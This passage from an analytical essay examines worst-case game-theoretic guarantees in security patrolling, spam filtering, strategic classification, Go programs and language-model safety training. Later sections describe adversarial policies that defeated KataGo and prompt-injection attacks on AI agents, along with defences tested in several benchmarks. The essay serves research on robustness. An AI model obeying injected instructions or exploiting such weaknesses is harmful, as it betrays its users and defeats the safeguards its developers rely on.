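Simulations by An and colleagues give another reason for this choice. When some patrols didn't go as planned, PROTECT's strategy did better than minimax at every λ they tried, from 0 to 6. Minimax leaves several targets tied for the defender's worst payoff, so a missed patrol at any of them lowers that payoff. PROTECT's strategy typically has only one such target. A minimax guarantee depends on the probabilities with which the defender actually patrols, which may differ from the planned ones.

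The Coast Guard compared its patrols before and after it adopted PROTECT in April 2011. The old schedules had a busy day and a quiet day each week, and on certain days crews visited some valuable targets less often than minor ones. Under PROTECT, the quiet day disappeared and the more valuable areas consistently received more visits. The comparison is only rough, because the published charts omit the numbers for security reasons and the Coast Guard had redrawn the patrol areas in the meantime. It measures the patrols' coverage and predictability, not attackers' behavior.

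A team of mock attackers assessed the port from the point of view of someone linked to al-Qaeda and judged that deterrence had improved. This is only indirect evidence about the prediction of behaviour, because it rests on the team's opinion of what an attacker would think. The team had also given boat crews better guidance on how to patrol, so the schedules may not have caused the improvement. Crews reported some illicit activity after the change and none before it, which could reflect better patrols or better reporting.

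Officers didn't always recognise randomness. One complained that in 60 days PROTECT had never started a patrol at 4 a.m. or 4 p.m. If each of the 24 hours is equally likely, the chance that 60 draws miss a particular hour is (23/24)⁶⁰, or about 8 per cent, so on average about two hours will be missing, as the officer saw. Adding patrols at those hours to make the schedule look fairer would have made it more predictable.

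### Fare checks on the Los Angeles Metro

The Metro provided a more controlled test. Many stations had no barriers, so the Sheriff's Department relied on officers to check tickets. In the first trials of TRUSTS, officers who stopped to write a citation or make an arrest often missed their next train and couldn't complete their patrol schedules.

Delle Fave, Jiang and colleagues, in *Game-Theoretic Security Patrolling with Dynamic Execution Uncertainty*, simulated this problem with riders who skip the $1.50 fare whenever the expected fine is lower. If officers abandoned their schedule after an interruption, a 5 per cent chance of delay raised evasion from 11.2 to 74.3 per cent. The researchers therefore planned the next action for every combination of place and time, so that delayed officers could get a new schedule on a smartphone from wherever they were. With this plan, evasion barely increased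 in the simulation.

In July and August 2013, the researchers tested this system on the Blue Line over 21 weekdays. Two officers patrolled for up to two hours a day and followed one kind of schedule each week, without being told which. They spent 855 minutes on computed schedules and 765 on schedules made by picking each action uniformly at random. Delays occurred about once every 48 minutes under both.

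Officers could also ask for a new schedule if they thought their location was a waste of time. They did so on eight of the ten days with random schedules and never with computed ones, so they probably noticed the difference. These requests let officers improve the random schedules with their own knowledge. *Security Games in the Field* (Delle Fave, Brown and colleagues, 2014) reports that the computed schedules still did significantly better. The researchers counted passengers checked and passengers caught, including those who received only a warning.

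Riders had little chance to learn the odds in 21 days of short patrols, so the researchers describe the trial as essentially a test of maximin, which doesn't depend on what riders have observed. But maximin guarantees a minimum revenue after riders respond in the most damaging way, and the trial counted people caught before most riders could respond. A schedule that favours crowded trains may catch many people at first and still leave gaps that regular riders later find. The result still suggests that a maximin schedule can outperform random patrols against people who aren't trying to exploit it.

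The Sheriff's Department also held a counter-terrorism exercise in which 80 officers in 14 teams patrolled ten stations for 12 hours. Security experts judged the computed schedules at least as good as those made by human schedulers. The exercise had no attackers, so it tested experts' opinion of the coverage.

Some of the inputs also reflected the agencies' existing habits. The researchers gave most teams an effectiveness of 0.7. For teams that usually work alone, they set the joint effectiveness to zero, though they note that any value below 0.7 would have kept those teams apart. Building in these habits probably made the schedules more practical, but it makes the experts' approval weaker evidence that the model was right.

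### Poachers and illegal fishing

Poachers are easier to study than terrorists because they attack often, spend less effort watching patrols, and leave more data (De Nittis and Trovò, 2018, *Machine Learning Techniques for Stackelberg Security Games*). PAWS uses such data to learn where poachers are likely to go. Rangers first tested it in Uganda's Queen Elizabeth National Park in April 2014.

In later field tests in Uganda and Cambodia, rangers searched areas that a model had rated at different levels of risk, and they generally found more snares and other signs of poaching where the ratings were higher. This is good evidence for the model's predictions, especially because patrol records alone can be misleading, as rangers only find snares where they look. But the tests didn't measure the most harm that poachers could do once they adapted to the new patrols, so they aren't evidence for or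 against a worst-case guarantee.

The US Coast Guard tried a more cautious approach to patrolling for illegal fishing in the Gulf of Mexico. From July to September 2014, a program called MIDAS planned six aircraft patrols a week over an area of 80 by 60 nautical miles. MIDAS fits behavioural models to past sightings and then plans for the worst case among a set of possible models. This protects the Coast Guard against choosing the wrong model from the set, but not against behaviour that none of the models allows.

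Planning for the worst case can lead to strange recommendations when rangers know little about part of a park. Suppose area A contains 10 snares and area B, which nobody has searched, contains either none or 40. If rangers spend a share x of their time in A and the rest in B, they remove a share x of the snares in A and a share 1 − x of those in B.

| Aim | Share of time in A | Snares removed if B has none | Snares removed if B has 40 |
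|---|---|---|---|
| Maximise the guaranteed number removed | 1 | 10 | 10 |
| Minimise the largest number left behind | 0 | 0 | 40 |
| Minimise the largest regret | 0.25 | 2.5 | 32.5 |

The first two aims sound almost identical, but rangers following them would go to opposite areas. Minimax regret compares each plan with the best plan for the number of snares actually in B. It gives the same plan whether the rangers count snares removed or snares left behind, and their regret is at most 7.5 snares. Under this plan the rangers also go into B, where they can find out how many snares there are.

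Researchers have proposed using minimax regret to plan anti-poaching patrols when it is unclear how strongly patrols deter poachers. They have tested this in simulations, which can't show whether real poachers respond within the assumed range.

### Why deterrence is hard to measure

Attacks that are deterred leave no record. Suppose an airport would face one attempted attack every ten years on average, and better patrols halve that rate. The chance of two years without an attempt is then 90 per cent with the better patrols and 82 per cent without them, so two such years are almost no evidence that the patrols worked.

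Counts of detected violations don't solve the problem, because either a rise or a fall can be interpreted as success. At Los Angeles airport, recorded violations rose after ARMOR's introduction and fell in later years. Researchers on the project attributed the rise to better detection and the fall to deterrence. Both interpretations may be correct, but the counts alone can't confirm them.

Jain and colleagues considered a study that would alternate between old and new schedules, as the Metro trial did, but decided against it. It would have needed long periods in which the number of travellers, the economy and the attackers' behaviour all stayed the same. Attackers watching the airport would also have responded to a mixture of the two strategies instead of to either one alone.

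Jain and colleagues suggest that the most conclusive evidence for ARMOR and IRIS may be that agencies adopted them and kept using them. But their account dates from 2010 and An and colleagues' from 2013, so neither shows whether the agencies still use these programs in 2026. Continued use would also be ambiguous evidence, because an agency could have good reason to keep ARMOR even if the program's model of attackers were wrong. ARMOR saves officers the work of writing schedules by hand, and people are bad at producing random sequences.

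The payoffs are just as hard to check, because experts can't ask terrorists how much they value each outcome. Jain and colleagues give the example of a target worth 30 to an attacker if it is unguarded and −10 if it is guarded. If a guard is there a share x of the time, the attacker expects 30 − 40x, so he would rather not attack once x exceeds 0.75. But if he values the publicity enough to make capture worth 0, he expects 30(1 − x), and only constant protection deters him.

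Maximin doesn't use the attacker's payoffs, but its guarantee still depends on the experts' scores for the defender. In the same example, the defender loses 20 points if an attack succeeds and gains 5 if it fails. With a guard there three-quarters of the time, the defender expects −1.25 from an attack, and nobody could check that number against a record of events at an airport. On the Metro, the payoffs are dollars from fares and fines. If the Sheriff's Department kept the same patrol probabilities on one line for a year, riders would have time to learn them, and revenue per rider could then be compared directly with the guaranteed minimum.

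## Do the guarantees hold for classifiers, game players and language models?

A computer can calculate the best way to place three guards at eight gates. Developers have to train a chatbot, because nobody can calculate the best one. They adjust its weights until it does well on examples, then release the result. Even if they are right about how people will respond, the guarantee also depends on how close the training came to the best commitment.

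### Spam filters

Brückner and Scheffer (2011), in *Stackelberg Games for Adversarial Prediction Problems*, treat a spam filter as the leader. The email provider chooses weights w, which give each email x a score w·x, and the filter blocks emails that score above zero. The senders, whom the model combines into a single follower, see the weights and rewrite each email xᵢ as xᵢ′. They want low scores but lose something by changing the message, so they minimise

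(1/n) Σᵢ [ s(w·xᵢ′) + (ρ/2) ‖xᵢ′ − xᵢ‖² ]

where n is the number of emails, s is the senders' loss from a high score, and ρ measures how costly it is to change an email. The provider minimises its errors on the rewritten emails, plus a penalty on large weights.

In the simplest version, the senders' loss is just the score. Their best rewrite is x′ = x − w/ρ, which lowers every score by ‖w‖²/ρ. With two features, weights of 2 and 1, and ρ = 5, each score falls by 1, so a spam email that originally scored 0.8 gets through. Doubling the weights doesn't help, because it doubles the original scores but quadruples the drop. The provider has to find weights that still separate spam from honest email after the rewriting. Each email has only one best rewrite, so the provider doesn't have to worry about ties.

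However, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2020) points out that the model assumes the provider has perfect information about the senders' costs and possible actions. The provider's optimisation problem also isn't convex, so the standard method may stop at a local optimum, a set of weights that no small change improves. *Low-Complexity Algorithm for Stackelberg Prediction Games with Global Optimality* (2026) gives a method that finds the global optimum in some games of this kind.

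Brückner and Scheffer trained each spam filter on 400 emails at a time and tested it on later emails from four collections, three of which covered several years. One filter modelled what senders wanted by assuming they had a logistic loss. In 80 comparisons with an ordinary filter, which did not model senders, it did significantly better 69 times and significantly worse six times. A worst-case filter, which assumed that senders gain whatever the email provider loses, beat the ordinary filter 50 times and lost to it eight times, but it beat the logistic filter only nine times and lost to it 48 times.

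However, the spammers had written these emails without seeing the filters. The tests show that the filters worked well as spam changed over time, which is easier than stopping a spammer who has studied the filter. In the one collection that covered only a few months, most methods did about equally well.

### People who change their features to pass

In *Strategic Classification*, Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015) study a similar game with people in place of emails. In their opening example, a school notices that children from homes with many books do well. If the school uses this to select students, parents can buy lots of books and leave them unread.

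The leader, called Jury, publishes a classifier f that accepts (+1) or rejects (−1) each person. The follower, Contestant, has features x and can change them to x′ at a cost c(x, x′). Contestant chooses x′ to maximise

f(x′) − c(x, x′)

and Jury wants f(x′) to match the correct decision about the original x as often as possible. Acceptance is worth 2 more than rejection, so Contestant changes x only if it can gain acceptance for less than 2.

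Suppose people's scores are spread evenly between 0 and 10, those with 5 or more are qualified, and each extra point costs 1. If Jury sets the pass mark at 5, everyone above 3 will raise their score to 5, and Jury will wrongly accept a fifth of the population. If it sets the mark at 7, only people above 5 will reach it, so Jury will make no mistakes. The table gives Jury's error rate under this assumption and several others.

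| How people respond | Pass mark 5 | Pass mark 6 | Pass mark 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone plays a best response | 20% | 10% | 0% |
| Nobody changes their score | 0% | 10% | 20% |
| Only unqualified people play a best response | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Everyone plays a best response, but a point costs only 0.5 | 40% | 30% | 20% |
| Everyone plays a best response, but a point costs 2 | 10% | 0% | 10% |

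A pass mark of 6 guarantees an error rate of 10 per cent whatever share of people respond, as long as qualified and unqualified people are equally likely to respond. Without that condition, all three marks have the same worst case of 20 per cent, so maximin gives no reason to prefer one. All these guarantees assume that people won't spend more than acceptance is worth to them. If unqualified people would spend any amount, Jury could do no better in the worst case than accept everyone, and would be wrong half the time.

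Hardt and colleagues found an efficient way to learn a nearly optimal classifier from examples when costs are separable, which roughly means that each set of features has a score and the cost of moving to a higher-scoring set is the difference between the two scores. Jury then only has to find the best cut-off score. They also proved that, for general costs, even getting close to the best classifier is NP-hard. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) shows that no polynomial-time method can always find even a local optimum unless the complexity classes P and PLS are the same, which would be surprising.

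Hardt and colleagues also tested their method on 7,076 short reviews from a Brazilian social network, half of them spam, after deliberately giving it the wrong costs. The method still beat a standard classifier when spammers made only small changes. But the spammers were simulated and always played a best response to the true costs, so the test covered the last two kinds of error in the table but not the second and third.

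### How sensitive is the result to the assumed response?

People who play a best response do just enough to pass, so their scores should bunch at the pass mark, with a gap just below it. Jagadeesan, Mendler-Dünner and Hardt (2021), in *Alternative Microfoundations for Strategic Classification*, looked for this pattern in earlier studies and mostly didn't find it. Many American lenders used a credit score of 620 as a cut-off, but the distribution of scores in a 2003 dataset was smooth around that point. In a field experiment in Kenya, an app paid people if it classified them as having high incomes. Participants who saw the exact formula tended to change their behaviour in the right direction, but by widely varying amounts.

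Scores in New York's high school exams bunched at the pass mark because teachers were adjusting the marks of students who had just failed. The bunching disappeared after reforms in 2012 largely stopped this. Teachers knew the rule and, unlike students, had complete control over the score. An attacker who can edit a file and resubmit it to a classifier is probably more like the teachers than the students.

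Knowing a classifier's rule doesn't ensure that people respond to it optimally. In the user study from *The Double-Edged Sword of Behavioral Responses in Strategic Classification* (2024), most participants responded suboptimally even after the researchers explained how much each feature counted.

Small departures from the best response can have large effects if the leader keeps retraining. Suppose 10 per cent of people in the example never change their scores, and Jury repeatedly picks the best pass mark for the latest data. At a mark of 5, the people who have raised their scores to 5 are all unqualified, so Jury raises the mark slightly to exclude them. People then raise their scores to the new mark, and this repeats until the mark reaches about 5.95. By then, nearly half of the people bunched at the mark are qualified, and Jury is also rejecting honest people with scores between 5 and the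 mark. Returning to 5 looks better on the current data, so Jury lowers the mark and the cycle starts again. Jagadeesan and colleagues proved that a stable mark exists if everyone plays a best response or if nobody responds, but not for any mixture of the two.

They also proved that, among a broad class of assumptions about behaviour, assuming best responses leads to the strictest pass mark. The class includes any behaviour in which people spend no more than acceptance is worth and are never rejected because the mark was lowered. A leader who overestimates how well people respond therefore sets a stricter mark and raises the cost to qualified people. In the example, a mark of 7 costs them 0.4 each on average, compared with 0.1 at a mark of 6 and nothing at 5.

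Jagadeesan and colleagues instead model a noisy response, in which each person aims at a pass mark slightly different from the real one. This removes the bunching, restores a stable mark and lowers the optimal mark. The leader must estimate the amount of noise, and the guarantee against errors in that estimate is weak. With one feature, if the estimated variance is 1 per cent too high, the bound guarantees only that the classifier's error rate is within 10 percentage points of the best possible. With a hundred features, the same mistake leaves the bound too loose to rule out any error rate.

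### Training a policy against the worst plausible followers

In *Learning to Play General-Sum Games Against Multiple Boundedly Rational Agents*, Zhao, Trott and colleagues (2023) tried to build robustness into training. Their leader faces several followers who also affect each other, like a government setting taxes for people who trade among themselves. The followers may settle into many different patterns of behaviour, and the leader prepares for the worst pattern.

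The patterns they consider are approximate coarse correlated equilibria, in which the followers may coordinate but none could gain more than ε on average by switching to a single fixed action. This extends Gan and colleagues' margin δ to groups of followers and also allows for followers who think ahead.

Finding the worst such pattern is NP-hard in general. Zhao and colleagues proved that an efficient method can approximate it in smooth games, where selfish behaviour can't make the group's outcome arbitrarily worse than coordination would. The approximation can be loose. In one standard class of traffic games, the method is only guaranteed to find a pattern at least 40 per cent as harmful to the leader as the worst equilibrium, so a leader who treated that pattern as the worst case could be far too optimistic.

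The method with the proven guarantee was also too slow for complex games, so the researchers replaced its main step with standard reinforcement learning, in which simulated followers learn by trial and error. Each follower's reward combines its own payoff with the harm it does to the leader. The program adjusts the weighting of the two to control how much payoff each follower gives up to harm the leader. The proof doesn't cover this version, so only experiments can show whether it works.

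They used it to train a tax policy for a simulated economy, then changed the taxpayers. The scores below measure social welfare, which combines equality and productivity.

| Taxpayers | No taxes | Economists' formula | Ordinary trained policy | Robust trained policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as in training | 326 | 381 | 386 | 375 |
| Less averse to risk | 527 | 597 | 628 | 646 |
| More averse to risk | 162 | 189 | 123 | 164 |
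| Much more random | 112 | 127 | 129 | 131 |

When the taxpayers were the same as in training, the robust policy raised welfare by 15 per cent compared with no taxes, but did 3 per cent worse than the ordinary trained policy. When taxpayers were more averse to risk, it did a third better than the ordinary policy. Zhao and colleagues write that the robust policy was within the standard error of the best policy for every type of taxpayer. Their own figures contradict this, since the economists' formula scored 189 ± 1 with the more risk-averse taxpayers and the robust policy scored 164 ± 9.

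The taxpayers were all learning programs, so the experiment can't show how people would respond. It also set ε to −30, which makes no sense as an allowance for mistakes. In practice the researchers could tune ε, and a designer couldn't choose it by measuring the size of people's mistakes.

### The defeat of superhuman Go programs

Go is a much better test of the zero-sum guarantee because the game is zero-sum and its rules define every legal move. A perfect player who took each colour equally often would win at least half its games, however strangely its opponent played.

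KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program in 2022, learned by playing against itself. An idealised form of this training converges to a Nash equilibrium, and so to a minimax strategy. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, tested how close KataGo had come by training a second program solely to beat it. This attacker could run KataGo's network on any position but couldn't see the weights, and KataGo didn't change while the attacker learned.

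Their first attacker won 99.9 per cent of its games against KataGo playing without search, and training it took 0.13 per cent of the computing power used to train KataGo. The researchers then added a rule to KataGo that blocked the attack, and the attacker lost all 1,000 games against the repaired program. They trained a new attacker against this version, using about 14 per cent of KataGo's training compute. It found a different weakness, in how KataGo evaluates large groups of stones that form a ring. The new attacker won 97 per cent of its games against the original KataGo, even when KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move, which makes it much stronger than the best human players. At ten million positions per move, which can take over an hour on a good home computer, KataGo still lost 36 of 50 games (72 per cent).

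The attacker was a poor Go player that lost to human amateurs, and it would have been no threat to a true minimax player. KataGo's results against strong players had shown that it was very good on average, but gave little information about its worst case. KataGo's own estimate of its chance of winning was typically above 99 per cent until shortly before its position collapsed.

People could also exploit the weakness. One of the researchers, an expert player, studied the attacker's games and then won more than 90 per cent of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server, without computer help. The researcher even won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start, which would normally make the game hopeless.

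Wang and colleagues define a player's exploitability as the difference between what a best response earns against that player and the minimax value of the game. Nobody can calculate it for Go, which has around 10¹⁷² possible positions. A successful attack gives only a lower bound on exploitability, and a failed attack is weak evidence that exploitability is low, because a better attacker may exist.

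KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting a small share of its practice games from positions of the kind the attacker exploited. The original attacker's win rate fell almost to zero. After more training, the attacker used a variation on the same idea to win 47 per cent of games against the repaired KataGo, which searched 4,096 positions per move.

*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2025) tests three kinds of repair: practice on hand-made positions, repeated rounds of attack and repair, and a different network design. Some of these stopped the known attacks, but none withstood attackers trained against the repaired program. *Beyond the Board* (2024), an account of the project by the research group FAR AI, reports that each version produced by the repeated rounds resisted all the earlier attackers, yet a new attacker still won 42 per cent of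 games against the final version when it examined 65,536 positions per move.

The repairs did make attacks harder. Wang and colleagues found that after the first repair, the attacker needed more computing power for each gain in its win rate. They thought that much more training of this kind might eventually make attacks infeasible. That would be useful, but the guarantee would hold only against attackers with limited computing power, while the minimax guarantee holds however much the attacker has.

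### Language models

Several recent papers treat safety training as a game between an attacker model, which writes prompts, and a defender model, which answers them. They differ on who moves first. In *Toward a Dynamic Stackelberg Game-Theoretic Framework for Agentic AI Defense* (2025), the defender leads each round with an answer, which the attacker sees before writing the next prompt. In *MAGIC* (2026), the attacker leads with a prompt and the defender replies. Each order describes part of a real conversation, but developers commit to the defender's policy before the conversation starts.

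*Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (2025) proves that in a zero-sum version of the game, a defender at a Nash equilibrium gives a safe answer to every prompt. *MAGIC* proves a similar result for a subgame-perfect equilibrium, in which the defender gives its best answer to every possible prompt, including those the attacker would never send. As the attacker and defender approach this equilibrium, the defender's answers become consistently safe.

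For the second result, *MAGIC* defines an answer as safe if its reward is at least zero. If every prompt has some safe answer, such as a refusal, then the answer with the highest reward must also be safe. The theorem assumes that the model has already been trained to find the best answer to every prompt, which is the difficult part. It also assumes that the rewards are right. If the reward function gives a harmful answer a positive score, that answer counts as safe under the theorem.

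Another weakness of the first result is that it depends on the game being zero-sum. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) argues that safety training is never zero-sum, because the attacker's and defender's aims aren't exact opposites. If so, a defender at a Nash equilibrium could still give dangerous answers to some prompts that the attacker has no reason to send but a real user with other aims might. *MAGIC* avoids this problem by requiring a best answer to every prompt.

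*Chasing Moving Targets* warns that the attacker and defender models must both keep adapting during training, because holding either one fixed prevents them from reaching the equilibrium and removes the guarantee. Releasing a model fixes the defender at whatever point training has reached, while attackers keep learning. KataGo was also fixed while its attackers kept learning.

The measured results are encouraging but much more modest than the theorems. In *GPT-Red* (2026), a defender trained against an attacker that kept learning became steadily more resistant to prompt injection, in which an outsider hides instructions in material the model reads. The improvement held on tests kept out of training, and learning attackers produced more robust defenders than the alternatives did. But the attackers often settled on a narrow class of strategies, and a defender trained against them may do badly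 against other strategies. Training each attacker against several defenders made its attacks more varied.

*Can You Trust Your Preference Models?* (2026) describes its training as a Stackelberg game. The follower looks for responses on which a group of preference models disagree, and the leader learns to resist. The test used 541 prompts with checkable instructions, such as a required closing phrase. A follower trained against a learning leader met all the instructions in 35 per cent of prompts, compared with 28 per cent for one trained against a fixed leader. This is evidence that training both sides helps, but the test measured obedience to instructions and did not measure performance on the worst prompt an adversary could write.

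Attackers who adapt to a defence do better than tests with a fixed set of attacks suggest. *AutoDojo* (2026), a benchmark for defences against prompt injection, attributes this to the attacker always moving after the defender has committed. The most robust defences it tested restricted where an AI agent could get the inputs for its tools, rather than trying to recognise malicious text. For example, if an assistant accepts the recipient of a payment only from its user, instructions in an incoming email can't change the recipient, whatever their wording. The designer then needs to list only the ways an email could affect a payment, rather than every possible email.

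### Which conditions fail?

The guarantees in these cases depend on four conditions. Language models fail all of them, but Go shows that failing one can be enough.

| Leader | Complete list of actions | Known payoffs | Exact optimisation | Limited attacker budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spam filter | Only for the features that the filter measures | Assumed | Local optimum with the standard method | Yes, if changing emails is costly |
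| Classifier for people | Only for the listed features | Assumed | Nearly, if costs are separable | Yes, if people spend no more than acceptance is worth |
| Trained tax policy | Yes, in the simulation | Roughly, within a margin | No | Followers sacrifice only a limited amount |
| Go program | Yes | Yes | No | Not needed by a perfect player, but needed by a real one |
| Language model | No | No | No | No firm limit |

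The budget may be the easiest condition to improve. A provider that can't rule out a successful prompt might still make one so hard to find that most attackers would give up, as Contestant does when passing costs more than 2. But Contestant bears the full cost of each change, while an attacker may be able to reuse someone else's work. Finding the weakness in KataGo took over 2,200 days of computing on a single graphics processor. Once the games were public, other players used the same idea to beat several more Go programs without repeating the search. A provider should therefore compare the cost of finding an attack with its value to everyone who could use it.

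## Why does worst-case planning fail when people mean to cooperate?

Most people who use an AI system aren't attacking it, and many want the same result as its designers. Suppose a robot and a person are emptying a room. Carrying the heavy table out together is worth 10. If the robot tries to lift it without the person's help, they get 0. The robot can also carry chairs out alone, which is worth 2 whatever the person does. Both care only about the result, so they receive the same payoff.

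| | Person helps | Person doesn't help |
|---|---|---|
| **Robot lifts the table** | 10 | 0 |
| **Robot works alone** | 2 | 2 |

A maximin robot works alone. Randomizing doesn't improve its guarantee, because a robot that lifts with probability p earns an average of only 2(1 − p) with a person who never helps, and this is highest at p = 0. But if the person helps with probability q, lifting earns 10q on average, which is more than 2 once q exceeds 0.2. With someone who helps nine times out of ten, the robot averages 7 points less per attempt by working alone than it would by lifting.

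The guarantee of 2 protects the robot from a person who refuses to help even though both lose 10 points as a result. An opponent in a zero-sum game benefits from minimising the leader's payoff, but when payoffs are shared, only a saboteur would do this, and no joint plan would be worth trying with such a person.

### A partner's mistakes cost the AI too

In a zero-sum game, the follower's mistakes can only help the leader. When payoffs are shared, F(x, j) equals L(x, j) for every follower action j, and so

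L(x, j) ≤ maxₖ F(x, k) = maxₖ L(x, k).

In a common-payoff game, the follower's best response gives the leader its highest payoff, and a mistake can only lower it. A leader who plans for a best response therefore calculates its maximum payoff, whereas the same calculation in a zero-sum game gives its minimum.

*On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this with two small games. In the competitive game, the AI makes a move that should earn it 3 and gets 7 when the person errs. In the cooperative game, it makes a move that should earn 8, but the person's error leaves them both with 1.

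Sharing payoffs does remove the danger of ties, since two responses that are equally good for the person are equally good for the AI. A bad response that loses the person r points loses the AI r points too. A δ-robust leader, which allows for mistakes smaller than δ, would therefore lift the table for any δ up to 10. Monotonic maximin would lift it too, because even the least helpful person it allows for helps half the time, so lifting earns at least 5 on average. The robot works alone only if its designer allows for very large mistakes, of 10 points or more.

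Maximin can work well with a partner. In the common-payoff version of the small two-by-two game, it selects row a, which is also the leader's part of the best joint plan. Maximin lowers the payoff when the best joint plan would go badly if the partner didn't play their part.

Randomising helps against an attacker but can be a handicap with a partner. Suppose a robot and a person carry food around a counter in a narrow kitchen. They earn 1 if they go round in the same direction and 0 if they collide. A maximin robot tosses a coin each time and earns 0.5 on average, whatever the person does. It couldn't do better against someone who wanted a collision. But a person who wants to avoid collisions can't raise the average either. If the robot always went clockwise, it would earn 1 each time once that person noticed.

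### Expecting too little or too much

An SSE leader makes the opposite assumption to maximin, that the person will respond perfectly. An AI trained by self-play makes a similar assumption because it practises only with copies of itself, which share its habits. The table compares the losses from the two assumptions in the lifting example.

| Chance that the person helps | Working alone earns | Lifting earns | Loss from always working alone | Loss from always lifting |
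|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| 0.1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.2 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 5 | 3 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 2 | 9 | 7 | 0 |
| 1 | 2 | 10 | 8 | 0 |

Expecting too little cooperation is the worse error here, but that depends on the payoffs. If a failed lift drops the table on someone's foot and is worth −40 points, lifting is better than working alone only when the person helps with probability above 0.84. A robot that always lifted could then score 42 points less than one that worked alone.

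Villin, Kleine Buening and Dimitrakakis (2025), in *A Minimax Approach to Ad Hoc Teamwork*, show how the pessimistic error can arise in training. Their method makes a program practise mostly with the partners that currently give it the lowest scores. They point out that if every plan scores equally badly with one possible partner, the program may practise only with that partner and learn nothing.

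Something similar happened in a three-round Prisoner's Dilemma, where each player earns 4 points per round if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. The worst partner always defects, so the program learned mainly to defect and had almost no practice with cooperative partners. It guaranteed itself 3 points but sometimes earned 9 fewer than it could have. Two copies that always defected against each other would have the same 9-point shortfall, earning 3 points each instead of the 12 each they would earn by cooperating.

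Yet the same method did best in a cooking game, where Villin and colleagues assumed that no partner could cancel out everything the program did. Their program averaged 196 points with new partners, compared with 151 for one that had practised equally with every training partner. All the partners were other programs, but the result suggests that maximin can work well in a team if the designer excludes saboteurs from the partners it plans for.

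### Commitment needs a partner who can follow it

Committing first can still work when payoffs are shared. The leader doesn't need to randomise and can simply commit to its part of the best joint plan. The person's best response is then to do the rest, which gives the team the highest payoff in the table. The commitment also settles which of several equally good plans to use, such as which way to walk around the counter. But the person has to understand the commitment and judge its consequences correctly.

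*Multi-View Decision Processes* (Dimitrakakis, Parkes and colleagues, 2017) studies a person who shares the AI's goals but has a mistaken model of the world. The AI commits to a policy, and the person chooses the response that is best under their own model. In one example, an AI drives a car on a motorway, and a human driver who overestimates the risk of an accident can override it but incurs a penalty for doing so.

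| Lane | True value | Value the driver expects |
|---|---|---|
| Fast | 10 | 3 |
| Middle | 9 | 5.5 |
| Slow | 8 | 6 |

Suppose that overriding the AI carries a penalty of 1. If the AI chooses the fast lane, the driver expects 3 from staying there and 5 from moving to the slow lane, after subtracting the penalty. The driver therefore overrides the AI, and together they get 8 − 1 = 7. If the AI chooses the middle lane, the driver expects 5.5 from staying there, so they stay and get 9. An AI that wrongly assumes the driver agrees with it chooses the fast lane and does worse than a driver without an AI, who would choose the slow lane and get 8. If the penalty were more than 3, the driver would accept the fast lane and they would get 10.

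Dimitrakakis and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations. When overriding carried only a small penalty, an AI that knew the driver's beliefs did best, and an AI that assumed those beliefs were correct did worse than the driver's own plan. Maximin would not help the AI choose a lane, because a driver who wanted to crash could do so from any lane.

They also proved a limit on how much the AI can lose by assuming that the person's model is right. If each step earns between 0 and 1 and a reward one step later counts for γ times as much, the loss is at most

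2γD/(1 − γ)²

where D measures the largest disagreement between the two models about what will happen next. Their simulations used γ = 0.95, which makes the limit 760D, although the total reward can't exceed 20. The limit is therefore no use once the person misjudges the chance of an accident by more than about 1.3 percentage points. Knowing that a partner is roughly right about the world doesn't guarantee much.

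No people took part in those simulations. *Game-Theoretic Modeling of Human Adaptation in Human-Robot Collaboration* (Nikolaidis, Nath and colleagues, 2017) reports an experiment in which 60 people each cleared a table with a robot arm three times. The payoff was the number of objects in the bins at the end of a round. The robot might knock a bin off the table unless the person moved the bin, and it couldn't lift the farther bottle unless the person first emptied it of water. People didn't know either fact at the start.

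| Robot's action | Person clears cups | Person also moves the bin | Person also moves the bin and empties the bottle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does nothing | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Picks up the closer bottle | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Picks up both bottles | 0 | 0 | 4 |

In the model, the person at first only clears cups. After seeing the robot try an action, the person learns the best response to that action with probability 0.9, but learns nothing about the robot's other actions. We can calculate each plan's expected reward from these assumptions.

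| Robot's plan | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing (maximin) | 2 | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| Closer bottle every time | 1 | 2.8 | 2.98 | 6.78 |
| Closer bottle once, then both | 1 | 0 | 3.6 | 4.6 |
| Both bottles every time | 0 | 3.6 | 3.96 | 7.56 |

The best plan is to fail in the first round, because the failure shows the person what to do. A robot that assumes people learn everything from a single demonstration picks the third plan instead. It expects 8.56 points but gets 4.6, because watching it pick up the closer bottle doesn't teach the person to empty the other one. That is less than it would get by doing nothing, so a robot that overestimates how much its partner learns can do worse than one that assumes its partner will sabotage it.

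In the experiment, the robot that expected partial learning earned 42 per cent more than the robot that expected complete learning. The advantage was 52 per cent when the experimenter told the robot whether the person had learned. People learned a little more slowly than in the model. Of those who worked with the robot that expected partial learning, 73 per cent knew what to do by the second round and everyone did by the third. At those rates, trying both bottles every time would earn about 6.9 points, still more than the 6 from doing nothing. Nikolaidis and colleagues didn't test a robot that did nothing, so the comparison with maximin is only a calculation.

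### The Overcooked experiments

Carroll and colleagues started much of the later debate by testing the reversal argument in a simplified version of *Overcooked*, a cooperative cooking video game. Two players put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, put it in a dish and deliver it, and both receive 20 points. The researchers used five kitchens, including one where the players easily bump into each other and another where neither player can make soup alone.

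The researchers recorded about 16 games between pairs of people in each kitchen and trained two models to imitate human play, each on half of the recordings. They used one model as a training partner for an AI and the other to stand in for a person in tests. For comparison, they trained one program by self-play and others in a small population of programs. These programs played very well with copies of themselves but much worse with the stand-in, and they struggled to match a program that simply imitated people. The AI trained with the human model did much better.

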